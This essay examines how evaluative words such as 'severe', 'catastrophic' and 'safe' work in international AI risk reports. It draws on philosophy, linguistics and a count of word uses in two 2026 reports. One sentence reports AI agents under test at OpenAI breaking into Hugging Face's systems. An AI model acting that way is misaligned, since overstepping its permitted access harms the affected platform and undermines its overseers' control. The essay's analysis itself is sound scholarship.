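# Evaluative words such as "catastrophic", "severe" and "safe" in AI risk findings

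## What evaluative words do in a risk finding

Scientists who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments report some of their findings in evaluative words, such as "severe", "catastrophic", "safe" and "adequate". A writer who uses one of these words both describes a state of the world and judges it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) has a typical example in its executive summary. It states that some "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but "could be severe if they materialise".

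A reader checking that finding would face two questions. The first is what would happen, such as how many people an AI-assisted cyberattack would hurt or how much money it would destroy. Evidence bears on this, even where it is thin. The second is whether an outcome of that size counts as severe. No experiment can answer that alone, because someone has to decide how much harm is enough. If one reader sets the threshold at ten deaths and another at ten million, they will take very different forecasts from the same sentence.

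Bengio and colleagues explain that governments started the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks. Severity is therefore supposed to help determine the size of the response, so an author who calls a risk "severe" gives a government a reason to do more, even if the author recommends nothing.

### Thick terms, thin terms and plain descriptions

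Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate *thick terms*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "courageous" as an example. Calling Jane courageous praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) lists "kind", "tactful", "selfish", "boorish" and "cruel" as thick terms. *Thin* terms, such as "good" and "wrong", express approval or condemnation but give little description. Words such as "red" and "water" only describe.

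Those are mostly words for people and what they do, but words for harm fit the same pattern. Take an attack on a hospital's computers. "The attack killed 60 people" is a plain description, and anyone with access to the records can check it. "The attack was bad" is thin. It condemns the attack and leaves open whether anybody died or the hospital merely lost a week of appointment data. "The attack was severe" lies between the two. A listener learns that the harm was large for its kind, and also that the speaker thinks it grave. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can peel the judgement off such a word and keep the description.)

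A thick term's *evaluative threshold* is the point on a scale of harm or protection at which the term starts to apply. Many ordinary words have thresholds without being evaluative. "Tall" starts to apply at a different height for jockeys than for basketball players, but nobody has to judge how much height is worth worrying about. The threshold for "severe" depends partly on a judgement of how much harm is worth worrying about, and partly on convention and context. A severe cold, for example, is much less harmful than a severe earthquake.

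Risk assessors distinguish *severity*, which is how bad a harm would be if it happened, from *likelihood*, which is how probable the harm is. Bengio and colleagues define *risk* in their glossary as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but they do not define severity. This definition leaves room for judgement about how to combine the two. A 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both give ten expected deaths. Some people would treat these risks as equal, while others would put more effort into preventing the larger disaster, because a society recovers more easily from 100 deaths than from 10,000.

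This makes "severe risk" ambiguous. It can mean a risk of severe harm, however unlikely, or a risk that is high once its likelihood is taken into account. In the finding from the 2026 report, "if they materialise" sets likelihood aside, so "severe" describes the harm, assuming it occurs. "Could" separately hedges how large the harm would be.

*Risk tolerance* is the level of risk that a person, organisation or society is willing to accept. It is different from the threshold for "severe", though the two are easy to confuse. A person can call a possible harm severe and still accept the risk, as when a patient agrees to an operation that carries a small chance of a severe complication. A town may also refuse to put up with a minor nuisance because it brings no benefit. The words "safe" and "adequate" depend much more closely on risk tolerance. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument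 that developers usually write about their own systems. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given setting, which nobody can make without some view of what is acceptable.

### Two panels that inform without prescribing

An *assessment panel* is a group of experts with a mandate to summarise evidence for governments without prescribing policy. Two international panels cover AI. The older grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and produces the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the panel. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the second edition, in a team of more than 30. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an Expert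 Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback on drafts. Senior researchers and reviewers from industry and civil society also comment on drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. The report contains no specific policy recommendations.

The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may come from the same country or employer, and none may be UN staff. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and military AI is outside their remit. Each year they are to produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". According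 to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and in March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July 2026, ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel describes the text as a broad consensus and adds that no member has to endorse every point, so some members may support a particular adjective more than others do. Members also write shorter briefs on single topics. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first, on how AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

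The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to emerging risks in its second edition, partly to complement the UN's work, while the UN panel also covers benefits, economic effects and human rights. But Bengio and two senior advisers to the 2026 report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. If both groups call something catastrophic, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be from two unconnected groups.

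Under both mandates, scientists establish what is known and governments decide what to do. Researchers at the United Nations University (2025) argue that keeping assessment apart from regulation preserves scientific credibility. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. Institutions that fail to keep this balance, he writes, lose their authority.

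Evaluative words are a problem for a panel that may not tell governments which risks to accept. The panel still has to describe the risks, and calling an outcome "severe" or "moderate" places it above or below a threshold. The panel's members sometimes give a figure instead, but often they have none. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence for risks that depend on future AI capabilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

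The panels have a reasonable defence, up to a point. Calling a harm severe is different from calling the risk unacceptable, so governments still decide what to accept. Some harms are also so large that the choice of threshold hardly matters. A pandemic that kills five million people is severe by anyone's standard, and a scientist who says so takes no side in a dispute about values. The defence is weaker for smaller or less certain harms, where some reasonable thresholds are above the forecast and others are below it. It is also weaker when the wording shifts from how large a harm is to whether the risk is acceptable. In the press release for the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that the risks "are too high". A risk can only be too high relative to some level that people ought to tolerate. Ressa was speaking as co-chair,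 and the remark is not one of the panel's findings, but a minister who reads the press release may not make that distinction.

Bland wording does not guarantee neutrality. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the preliminary report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio argues that the panel ended up doing politics while trying to be neutral, because the omission hides who is accountable. This complaint is about a definition, but the same thing can happen with adjectives. A panel that replaced "severe" with "notable" throughout would also be telling its readers how much to worry.

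### Three ways to disagree over "this risk is severe"

Suppose a government asks two experts, Ruth and Marco, about attackers who might use an AI system to shut down hospital computers across the country. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The experts have the same data and agree on every forecast. Both put the chance of such an attack in the coming year at 5%. They also agree on how many people it would kill:

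| Number of deaths | Chance, if the attack happens | Chance in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 90% | 4.5% |
| At least 50 | 60% | 3% |
| At least 200 | 15% | 0.75% |
| At least 1,000 | 1% | 0.05% |

The right-hand column is the middle one multiplied by 5%. Ruth calls an attack severe if it kills at least 50 people, and Marco only if it kills at least 1,000. Ruth therefore reports a 3% chance of a severe attack this year, and Marco reports a 0.05% chance, which is sixty times smaller. They have no factual dispute, but a minister who saw only those two reports would conclude that one of the experts had the facts badly wrong, and might well pay for more research, which would not help. Even if the attack took place and everyone knew it had killed 60 people, Ruth would call it severe and Marco would not.

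They could have disagreed about the facts. Marco might have expected hospitals to switch to paper records within the hour, so that hardly anyone would die. Then they would be disputing the table, and evidence from past computer failures or a drill could bring them closer to agreement.

Even if Ruth and Marco agree on the table, they may still disagree *about the meaning of the word*. Marco may have worked at an agency whose scale ran from "moderate" through "serious" to "severe", and which called an attack with 60 deaths "serious". Marco would still rank the attack where Ruth does among the country's threats and would spend the same amount to prevent it. If they stopped using the word "severe" and gave only numbers of deaths, they would have nothing left to disagree about. The ambiguity in "severe risk" can cause the same kind of misunderstanding, because Ruth may be describing only the harm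 while Marco is also considering the 5% likelihood.

Or they may disagree *about what matters*. Suppose both use "severe" to mean bad enough to justify emergency measures by the national government. Ruth thinks 60 deaths in hospital are bad enough, partly because the patients had no way to protect themselves. Marco points out that more people than that die on the country's roads every month, and the government declares no emergency. They would still disagree about whether the government should act if they stopped using the word "severe", and neither more data nor a dictionary would settle it.

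A rough test is to give both people the same forecasts, remove the disputed word, and see what they still disagree about. Real disputes are rarely as clear-cut as this one, and meaning and values are especially hard to separate once an institution attaches consequences to a word. If a law obliged companies to report every "severe" incident, a company that argued for a narrow definition would be arguing about both language and its own duties.

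Panel members are better placed to deal with some of these disagreements than others. They can narrow a factual dispute by gathering better evidence, and they can prevent a verbal one by stating the threshold at which each word applies. But their skill at forecasting 60 deaths gives them no special authority to settle a disagreement about how much those deaths matter.

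## Can the evaluation be separated from the description?

A panel could replace "severe" with "at least 50 deaths". If the word's description can be separated from its evaluation, the panel can turn the description into a number and let readers make their own evaluation. If the two can't be separated, it is hard to see how a number could pick out the same cases as the word. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly over words that describe people, such as "cruel" and "courageous". Vayrynen surveys the arguments.

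### A description plus an attitude

R. M. Hare thought that a thick term has both a descriptive and an evaluative meaning, and that the descriptive meaning is more firmly attached. Listeners can understand a laissez-faire capitalist who uses "selfish" as praise, but they would be confused if someone used it to describe giving money away. With "good", the evaluative meaning is more firmly attached. If someone calls torture good, listeners may be appalled, but they still recognise that the speaker is expressing approval.

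"Severe" is a less clear case. Listeners would understand a terrorist who called an attack severe and was delighted about it. But if someone called a ten-second website outage severe, listeners might think the speaker had misunderstood the word, or only that the speaker worried too much. "Severe" is a loose description that means little more than "large" when applied to a harm. Samuel Scheffler suggested that thickness comes in degrees, and if so, "severe" is much thinner than "cruel".

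Simon Blackburn had a practical reason for keeping description and attitude apart. Some people call adult women "cute", reacting with admiration to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. A critic needs to be able to point to the appearance and reject the admiration, and Blackburn thought this impossible if the word fuses them. Someone who reads a panel's findings may be in the critic's position, accepting that an attack would cost $500 million and still thinking the alarm in "severe" misplaced. (Philosophers who believe in fusion can reply that a fused concept still implies *some* plain description, which gives the critic enough to work with.)

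Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka worked out in more detail how the evaluation might be separated from the description. They define "distributively just" to mean, roughly, that a thing is good and that it has certain properties as a distribution, which the definition does not list, that make any distribution with them good. Defined the same way, "x is severe" would mean that x is a harm, that x is gravely bad, and that x has some unlisted features of size, duration and so on that make any harm with them gravely bad.

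"Safe" is more like "courageous" as Elstein and Hurka analyse it. They hold that a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. Applying this definition requires a view of which goals are good, so the description contains an evaluation in addition to the one governing the whole word. "Safe" might similarly mean "acceptable because unlikely to harm anyone", and applying that requires a view of what harms people. For example, whether a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it is safe depends partly on whether the dependence is a harm. Elstein and Hurka's method therefore splits both words into evaluative and descriptive parts but doesn't yield a number for either word.

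### The outsider who does not share the concern

Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "thick concept", held that such concepts are guided by the world and guide action at the same time. John McDowell supplied the best-known argument against splitting them:

1. Suppose a thick concept splits into an attitude and a plain description that covers exactly the same cases. Then someone could learn to apply the concept correctly, even to new cases, without understanding the attitude.
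2. Nobody could do that.
3. So the concept does not split in this way.

Someone who could not imagine disapproving of overt sexual display would struggle to predict which new dance or joke a traditional community would call "lewd".

McDowell's claim that nobody could predict verdicts of "severe" without the attitude behind them is doubtful for familiar harms on a single scale, but plausible for new kinds of harm, which include many of the risks that AI panels assess. An analyst who is indifferent to every kind of harm might read the files of an agency whose staff have sorted several hundred incidents into severe and not severe. If the incidents differ only in how many people died, she will soon spot the cut-off and predict the next verdict. But suppose an AI system then corrupts a country's land registry. Nobody dies, but millions of people can no longer prove that they own their homes, and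 the files contain nothing like it. To predict the staff's verdict, she has to work out what worried them about the earlier cases, which means taking up their point of view, at least in imagination.

Elstein and Hurka can accept all of this. As Vayrynen points out, McDowell's argument counts only against the idea that a thick term has a plain description that applies to exactly the same cases, and Elstein and Hurka's definitions do not need one. Their definitions leave open which features make something bad, and the indifferent analyst could not fill these in. Philosophers on both sides can accept that no plain description, and so no number, will match "severe" in every new case, which matters more to someone drafting a risk finding than who wins the dispute. A formula might still happen to match the word, as "H2O" turned out to match "water", but nobody has found one even for "cruel".

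### An evaluation that comes from use

Vayrynen argues instead that the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning and that listeners infer it from how people use the word. Part of the evidence is that people who reject traditional sexual morality are as reluctant to say that Isolde *isn't* chaste, or to ask whether she is, as they are to call her chaste. If "Isolde is chaste" asserted that sexual restraint is good, denying the sentence or turning it into a question should remove that assertion. The approval remains, so Vayrynen treats it as background to what the sentence asserts. Listeners infer it because everybody knows that people who say "chaste" mostly approve of chastity. A careful speaker can also set the approval aside, for instance by saying that Isolde is chaste in a neutral sense, whether or not chastity is good.

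"Severe" behaves somewhat like this. A minister who asks "Is this risk severe?" takes for granted that harm above some level calls for concern. Yet it makes sense to say "The outage was severe on the company's five-point scale, whether or not anyone should lose sleep over it", or "The toy is safe under the regulations, but I wouldn't give it to a child".

Those who think evaluation is part of the meaning can answer that these sentences use the words in a technical sense. Hare noticed that "a good effluent" is a purely descriptive term in manuals on sewage disposal. But if Vayrynen is right, a panel that defines "severe" as 50 deaths changes what it asserts, though readers may still infer concern because of how everyone else uses the word.

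### Experiments on taking the evaluation back

Until recently, philosophers relied on their own intuitions about such sentences. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, ran what they describe as the first experiment on the question. They used a standard test from the philosophy of language, which checks whether a speaker can take back something a sentence conveys without contradiction. If so, the sentence *suggests* it rather than *entails* it. For example, "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left a few, but the speaker can add that she may have eaten them all. Calling an object a couch entails that it is furniture, so a speaker who then denies that it is furniture contradicts themselves.

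The experimenters recruited 868 native English speakers online and dropped 89 who failed a training round on what a contradiction is. The remaining 779 read sentences in which a speaker used one of twelve thick terms and then withdrew the evaluation, for example by calling Amy rude and adding that this was not to say anything negative about her. Six were negative (such as "cruel" and "selfish") and six positive (such as "honest" and "generous"). Some participants saw the terms applied to a person's behaviour and others to a person's character. Separate groups read the comparison sentences. Everyone rated whether the speaker was contradicting herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

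| What the speaker took back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Something the words entail (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Evaluation in a negative term, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative term, about character | 7.21 |
| Evaluation in a positive term, about character | 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a positive term, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| Something the words generally suggest (some cookies, not all) | 3.04 |
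| Something the words suggest only in a particular setting | 2.70 |

The results count heavily against the idea that the evaluation is a mere conversational suggestion, which Blackburn had sometimes put forward. With positive and negative terms pooled, the ratings fell slightly but significantly below those for entailment, and for negative terms alone the researchers found no significant difference. The researchers had predicted that negative terms would score higher than positive ones, although no existing philosophical account had. Among the terms for behaviour, "cruel" scored 8.05 and "honest" only 5.12. (The benchmark was not uniform either: the couch sentence scored 8.07, and a similar one about a lake 6.10.)

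Willemsen and Reuter think their data favour the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. Vayrynen disagrees because they tested only blunt withdrawals of the evaluation, which should sound contradictory on the background view too. More roundabout withdrawals, with phrases like "whether or not this is a good thing", would distinguish the theories better.

Later studies also found the gap between positive and negative words. *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) found it even for the thin terms "good" and "bad". *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) tested statements in which a speaker used an evaluative word and added that they meant it "in a fully neutral way". Each of 700 participants rated how contradictory one such statement was. The mean rating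 for negative thick terms was clearly above the midpoint of 5. For positive thick terms it was 4.90, but most ratings were near the ends of the scale, with some participants seeing no contradiction at all and others a flagrant one.

Their explanation is that people expect one another to be minimally decent. Calling somebody "honest" can mean that they did no more than they should, which deserves no praise, whereas no amount of cruelty is expected. In a further study, 340 participants rated behaviour described by negative terms an average of 1.66 points from "exactly what I expect", compared with 0.91 points for positive terms.

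None of these experiments included "severe" or "safe". If the pattern carries over, a panel that writes "severe" and adds that it intends no evaluation will sound contradictory to most readers. "Safe" should be easier to use without evaluating, because it can mean that a product meets the minimum anyone would expect. The pattern may not carry over in full, though. One possible explanation of the gap is that harsh words damage reputations, so people refuse to let a speaker disown the evaluation. That reason wouldn't apply to a cyberattack, which has no reputation to damage. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, identify evaluative adjectives in large collections of text by how "truly" and "really" modify them. Researchers could look for evidence by trying this method on the vocabulary of risk, without running another survey.

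### Where the threshold comes from

Linguists who study gradable adjectives, which are adjectives that apply to a greater or lesser degree, have a separate account of why "severe" has no fixed threshold. On the standard analysis, a sentence such as "the attack was severe" compares two quantities:

severity(*x*) ≥ *θ*(*c*)

Here *x* is the attack, *c* is the context and *θ* is the threshold that the context supplies. Much of the context is a comparison class, the things speakers are comparing *x* with. For "tall", the comparison class might be jockeys or basketball players.

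In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally sort gradable words by whether their scale is closed (has an end) or open, and by whether their threshold is absolute or depends on context. "Severe" is like "tall" in that its scale is open and its threshold depends on context. A harm is not severe merely because it is greater than zero, and the scale has no maximum. Human extinction may be the worst possible harm, but English speakers still don't call it "completely severe". A sentence that says only that an AI risk "could be severe" leaves readers to choose which harms to compare it with. Even readers who know the comparison class still have to decide how far above the ordinary a harm must be to count as severe.

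"Safe" works differently. Rotstein and Winter, in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, pair it with "dangerous" as "clean" pairs with "dirty". "Dangerous" describes the presence of danger and "safe" its absence, so the scale of safety has a top end, where no danger remains. This shows in the modifiers each word accepts. People say "completely safe" and "slightly dangerous", but "slightly safe" is odd. "Pretty severe" implies severe, while "pretty safe" often suggests that some danger remains.

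Strictly, "safe" means danger(*x*) = 0, and almost nothing qualifies. In practice people use the word loosely, as they call a glass empty when a few drops are left in it. An engineer who certifies a lift as safe means danger(*x*) ≤ *τ*, where *τ* is a small amount of danger that people will tolerate. Choosing *τ* takes a value judgement, and a reader who takes "safe" to mean "free of danger" will not notice that judgement. This reading of "safe" fits well with Niklas Möller's argument that "risk" and "safety" are themselves thick concepts.

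Another problem with the formula for "severe" is that its left-hand side treats severity as one quantity. In *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, Sassoon observes that standard theories give each adjective a single dimension per context, such as height, and argues for paying attention to adjectives with several. "Severe" is one of these, since harm can involve deaths, injuries, money, and damage that nobody can undo.

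Suppose one attack kills 20 people and costs $50 million, while another kills 2 and costs $1 billion. If each death counts as much as a loss of $10 million, the totals are $250 million and $1.02 billion, so the costlier attack is more severe. If each death counts as much as a loss of $100 million, the totals are $2.05 billion and $1.2 billion, so the deadlier attack is more severe. People who weigh deaths and money differently can therefore disagree about which attack is worse, so value judgements enter before anybody sets a threshold for severity.

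### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova discusses how value judgements enter research on human well-being, and most of her argument also applies to risk. She calls a hypothesis *mixed* if it makes an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed, because a researcher has to decide what it is for a life to go well before measuring well-being. "Slow software updates make severe attacks on hospitals more likely" is also mixed. Alexandrova limits the definition to causal and statistical claims only for simplicity, so a forecast that a severe attack will happen raises the same issue.

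She distinguishes mixed claims from six more familiar ways in which values enter science:

- People value knowledge, which is why they do science at all.
- Values help to decide which topics researchers study.
- Ethical rules limit what researchers may do to people and animals.
- Values may tip the balance between theories that fit the evidence equally well.
- Values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim.
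- Values can lead to wishful thinking and fraud.

A panel could be faultless on all six counts and still make mixed claims. Even if it studied the right topics, demanded the right amount of evidence and wanted only the truth, its forecast of a "severe" attack would rest on a judgement of how much harm is severe.

### Nagel's way out

Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), thought that scientists could keep value judgements out of their findings by distinguishing two uses of a word like "anaemic". A vet is *characterising* an animal's blood when reporting that it meets the definition of anaemia, and *appraising* the condition when saying that it is bad for an animal. Alexandrova, who calls characterising "estimating", turns the distinction into a method for replacing a mixed claim with a conditional one. Ruth and Marco, the two experts who agreed on every forecast about hospital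 attacks but not on what to call severe, could both accept the sentence "If 'severe' means at least 50 deaths, the chance of a severe attack this year is 3%".

Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose what follows the "if", and she considers three ways a follower of Nagel could do so. First, scientists could adopt the community's meaning of the word, but communities disagree, and any way of settling the disagreement is a value judgement. Second, they could work through every definition. Psychologists have three main conceptions of well-being (pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing), but other traditions add knowledge of God or a meditative state, and any decision about where to stop the list is also a value judgement.

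This second objection is weaker for severity. Unlike conceptions of well-being, which differ in kind, thresholds for deaths lie on a single scale, so a forecaster can give the chance of at least 10 deaths, at least 50, at least 200 and so on without favouring any of them. The objection becomes strong again when a finding involves several kinds of harm, because there is no short list of all the ways to weigh lives against money.

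The remaining option is a division of labour, with philosophers or elected politicians defining the terms and scientists doing the measuring. Alexandrova replies that value judgements keep coming up during the research. For example, scholars who see divorce as a transformation as well as a loss will study how people cope for years afterwards, not only through the first shock. Counting deaths from a hospital attack raises similar questions, such as whether to include a patient who dies eight months later because a scan was late. She also thinks that scientists learn about values by learning facts. Developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what institutions do to orphans, and a division of labour would waste that knowledge.

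In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, Holroyd argues that Alexandrova conflates two questions: whether scientists should make their claims conditional, and whether doing so would free science of values. He answers yes to the first and no to the second. Conditional claims are harder to misuse. If an economist reports that "class" predicts saving, a colleague may assume that "class" means occupation when the economist had asked people which class they felt they belonged to. Stating the condition also prompts others to test other definitions. Scientists can still defend their choice of definition elsewhere in the paper, so their knowledge about values need not be wasted. But Holroyd agrees with Alexandrova that choosing the definition remains evaluative.

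David Ludwig also objects that the job of removing value judgements never ends. A sociologist who studies whether religious people have more friends must define "religious" and "friend", and those definitions will contain further disputed words. Holroyd replies that scientists can still remove the value judgements from their main conclusions, and that this is worth doing even if others remain, just as laws against theft are worth having even though some burglars get away.

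Holroyd's position seems right for an assessment panel. Many readers of a summary finding will never open the chapter that defines "severe", so the finding itself should state the condition the word refers to. The panel's reasons for choosing that definition can go in the chapter.

### Alexandrova's rules

Alexandrova thinks mixed claims bring two dangers in particular. *Imposition* happens when scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. *Inattention* happens when they fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. Her example is a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

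The usual safeguards of objectivity do not remove these dangers. Open criticism from many perspectives helps, but critics may argue for years about the quality of a measure without noticing the values in it. Another common safeguard, impartiality, in its usual form forbids moral and political values from determining which hypotheses scientists accept. No mixed claim could meet that standard. For example, a researcher who defines well-being so that only virtuous people can have it is bound to find little of it among sociopaths. Alexandrova accepts a weaker standard, which allows values no further part once researchers have settled their definitions, methods and standards of evidence. Under this standard, members of a panel that has settled on 50 deaths must not let their hopes or fears affect the forecast. But the panel could meet the standard even if 50 was an unreasonable choice.

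She therefore adds three rules. The first is to *unearth the value judgements* in methods and measures. Sometimes a sentence in the methods section is enough, though authors should also acknowledge that alternatives exist and that the disagreement is partly about values.

Next, researchers should *check whether the disagreement matters*. If a finding holds on every reasonable definition, they don't need to settle on one. Ruth and Marco would both call an attack with 5,000 deaths severe, so a panel could use the word for it without taking sides. They disagree about an attack with 60 deaths, so calling that one severe would take a side. The choice of definition also matters in research on income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether growth makes a country better off depends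 on the measure.

When the disagreement does matter, the last rule is to *consult the relevant parties*, including the people the research will affect. Britain's statistics office did this between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public what a measure of national well-being should contain.

Claims that follow these rules have what Alexandrova calls procedural objectivity. People can trust the values in them because those values have survived open scrutiny. Besser's review of *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, where Alexandrova developed the account, is largely approving, but notes that the account leaves philosophers little to do and that some will think Alexandrova hands disputes over to politics too quickly. The worry is fair for severity. A consultation can establish that most people would call 50 deaths severe, but they may not have thought about how 50 deaths compare with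 5,000 lost homes. Alexandrova admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work, and says only that it seems wrong not to try.

### What fixing a number settles

If an agency, after a consultation, defines a severe attack as one that kills at least 50 people within 30 days, a clerk or a computer program can apply the word using death certificates. The clerk need not care about anyone who died. If two clerks disagree, either one has miscounted or they differ over what caused a particular death. The definition helps because evidence can settle most arguments about the word.

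But somebody chose 50 over 5 or 500, deaths over injuries, and 30 days over a year. Evidence can inform those choices. The agency may have learned, for instance, that regional hospitals can cope with 20 extra deaths in a month but care for other patients starts to break down at around 50. That finding supports a threshold of 50 only for someone who thinks the aim is to prevent a breakdown in care.

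The clerk will also record "not severe" for an attack that blinds 400 people and kills none. When the agency's staff object, they are comparing the rule with the concern that led them to write it, and they will need to understand that concern to amend the rule sensibly.

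## How the international AI reports use these words

Neither of the international panels on AI has set thresholds for adjectives such as "severe" and "catastrophic". If an agency defines a severe attack as one with at least 50 deaths, its clerks know where the threshold is, even if people dispute the number. Both panels write for ministers and officials, mostly in ordinary English, and readers have to work out from the surrounding sentences how much harm each word stands for.

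### What the authors define

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, ends with a glossary of more than 150 terms. The glossary includes everyday words such as "adoption", "privacy" and "hacking", but has no entry for "severe", "severity", "serious", "extreme", "catastrophic", "adequate" or "harm".

Some of the reports' definitions rely on words they leave undefined, such as "serious", which readers must interpret for themselves. The reports define the "evidence dilemma" as the choice policymakers face before strong evidence about a new technology is available. Acting early may produce useless regulation, while waiting risks "allowing serious harms to occur without adequate safeguards". They define "critical sectors" as those where AI failures or misuse pose "especially serious risks".

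The entry for safety defines a safe AI system as one that is "unlikely to cause harm", whether through misuse or malfunction. The report defines risk by both probability and severity, but this definition mentions only probability. Read literally, it would make a chatbot that often causes minor harm, such as a spoiled dinner, unsafe, and a system with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic safe. Readers are surely meant to take the size of the harm into account, but the definition doesn't explain how.

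The international AI reports warn, in a footnote and in the glossary, that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, so an official who knows the Act will not misread the term. They give no such warning about "severe", although companies and regulators also use that word in their own ways.

The gap matters most in the conclusion, where Bengio and colleagues write that contributors disagree about "how severe risks may become" and about how far current safeguards "will prove adequate". Without definitions, a reader can't tell whether the contributors disagree about forecasts or about thresholds, as Ruth and Marco do over hospital attacks.

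The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no glossary, but the panel explains many terms in the text. For example, it explains "AI washing" as false or exaggerated claims about what AI can do. It also explains two evaluative expressions. The panel promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that evaluates data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", and it describes "good jobs" as those with fair pay, autonomy for workers and a reliable path to social dignity.

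Both explanations narrow the value judgement but don't remove it, because each contains another evaluative word ("undue" and "fair"). A critic who thinks the panel was too gloomy can now hold it to its own standard. But the explanation of "balanced" doesn't cover the panel's much later use of "balanced approach" to governance, which means a mixture of binding laws and voluntary measures. Still, the panel explained an evaluative word in one sentence, and it could have done the same for "catastrophic".

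### Seventeen uses in the safety report

This count covers the adjectives "severe", "serious", "extreme", "catastrophic", "adequate" and "inadequate" in part of the safety report, but not the noun "severity" or the adverb "extremely". The sample consists of the executive summary, the introduction, the sections on reliability and loss of control, and the section on risk management as far as the eighth company in its table of safety frameworks. The columns show what in the context, if anything, indicates where the threshold is.

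| Word | Uses | A named outcome | A comparison | Nothing | No threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| catastrophic | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| extreme | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| serious | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| inadequate | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| adequate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

In four of the six cases with a named outcome, it is human extinction. All four are in the section on loss of control, which covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues mention outcomes "as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" and "as extreme as the extinction of humanity". They then use "such catastrophic outcomes" and "potentially extreme severity" to refer back to extinction.

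In the fifth case, the authors say AI failures in medicine could cause "severe harm", and give misdiagnosis, inappropriate treatment and wrongful denial of care as examples. This case is borderline because the effects of a misdiagnosis may range from brief worry to death, and a stricter count would put it under "nothing". In the sixth, the authors call tests before release "inadequate" because some faults appear only once people are using a system.

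"Severe" needs no threshold in the remark that scenarios vary in "how severe and widespread their effects are". "How severe" refers to a scale without implying that any effect is high on it, just as asking how tall someone is doesn't imply that they are tall.

The nine uses with no help from the context include both of those in the executive summary: some emerging risks "could be severe", and waiting for conclusive data may expose society to "potentially serious negative impacts". In the introduction, the effects of misuse, failures and disruption "can be severe". Four more come from the authors' descriptions of company policies. The other two are the "serious risks" that companies plan for and the safeguards that may "prove inadequate". (The authors do list the subjects that most companies cover, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but not how bad an event would have to be.)

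The context therefore helps most with risks such as extinction, which is severe on any plausible threshold. Readers need more help with the executive summary, which covers fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and lonely users of chatbots, because which of these risks count as severe depends on the threshold.

### Twelve uses in the UN panel's report

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is shorter, so these counts cover all of it except the references. "Serious" occurs six times, "severe" and "catastrophic" twice each, and "adequate" and "adequately" once each. "Extreme" occurs only once, in "extreme ultraviolet lithography", a method of making computer chips.

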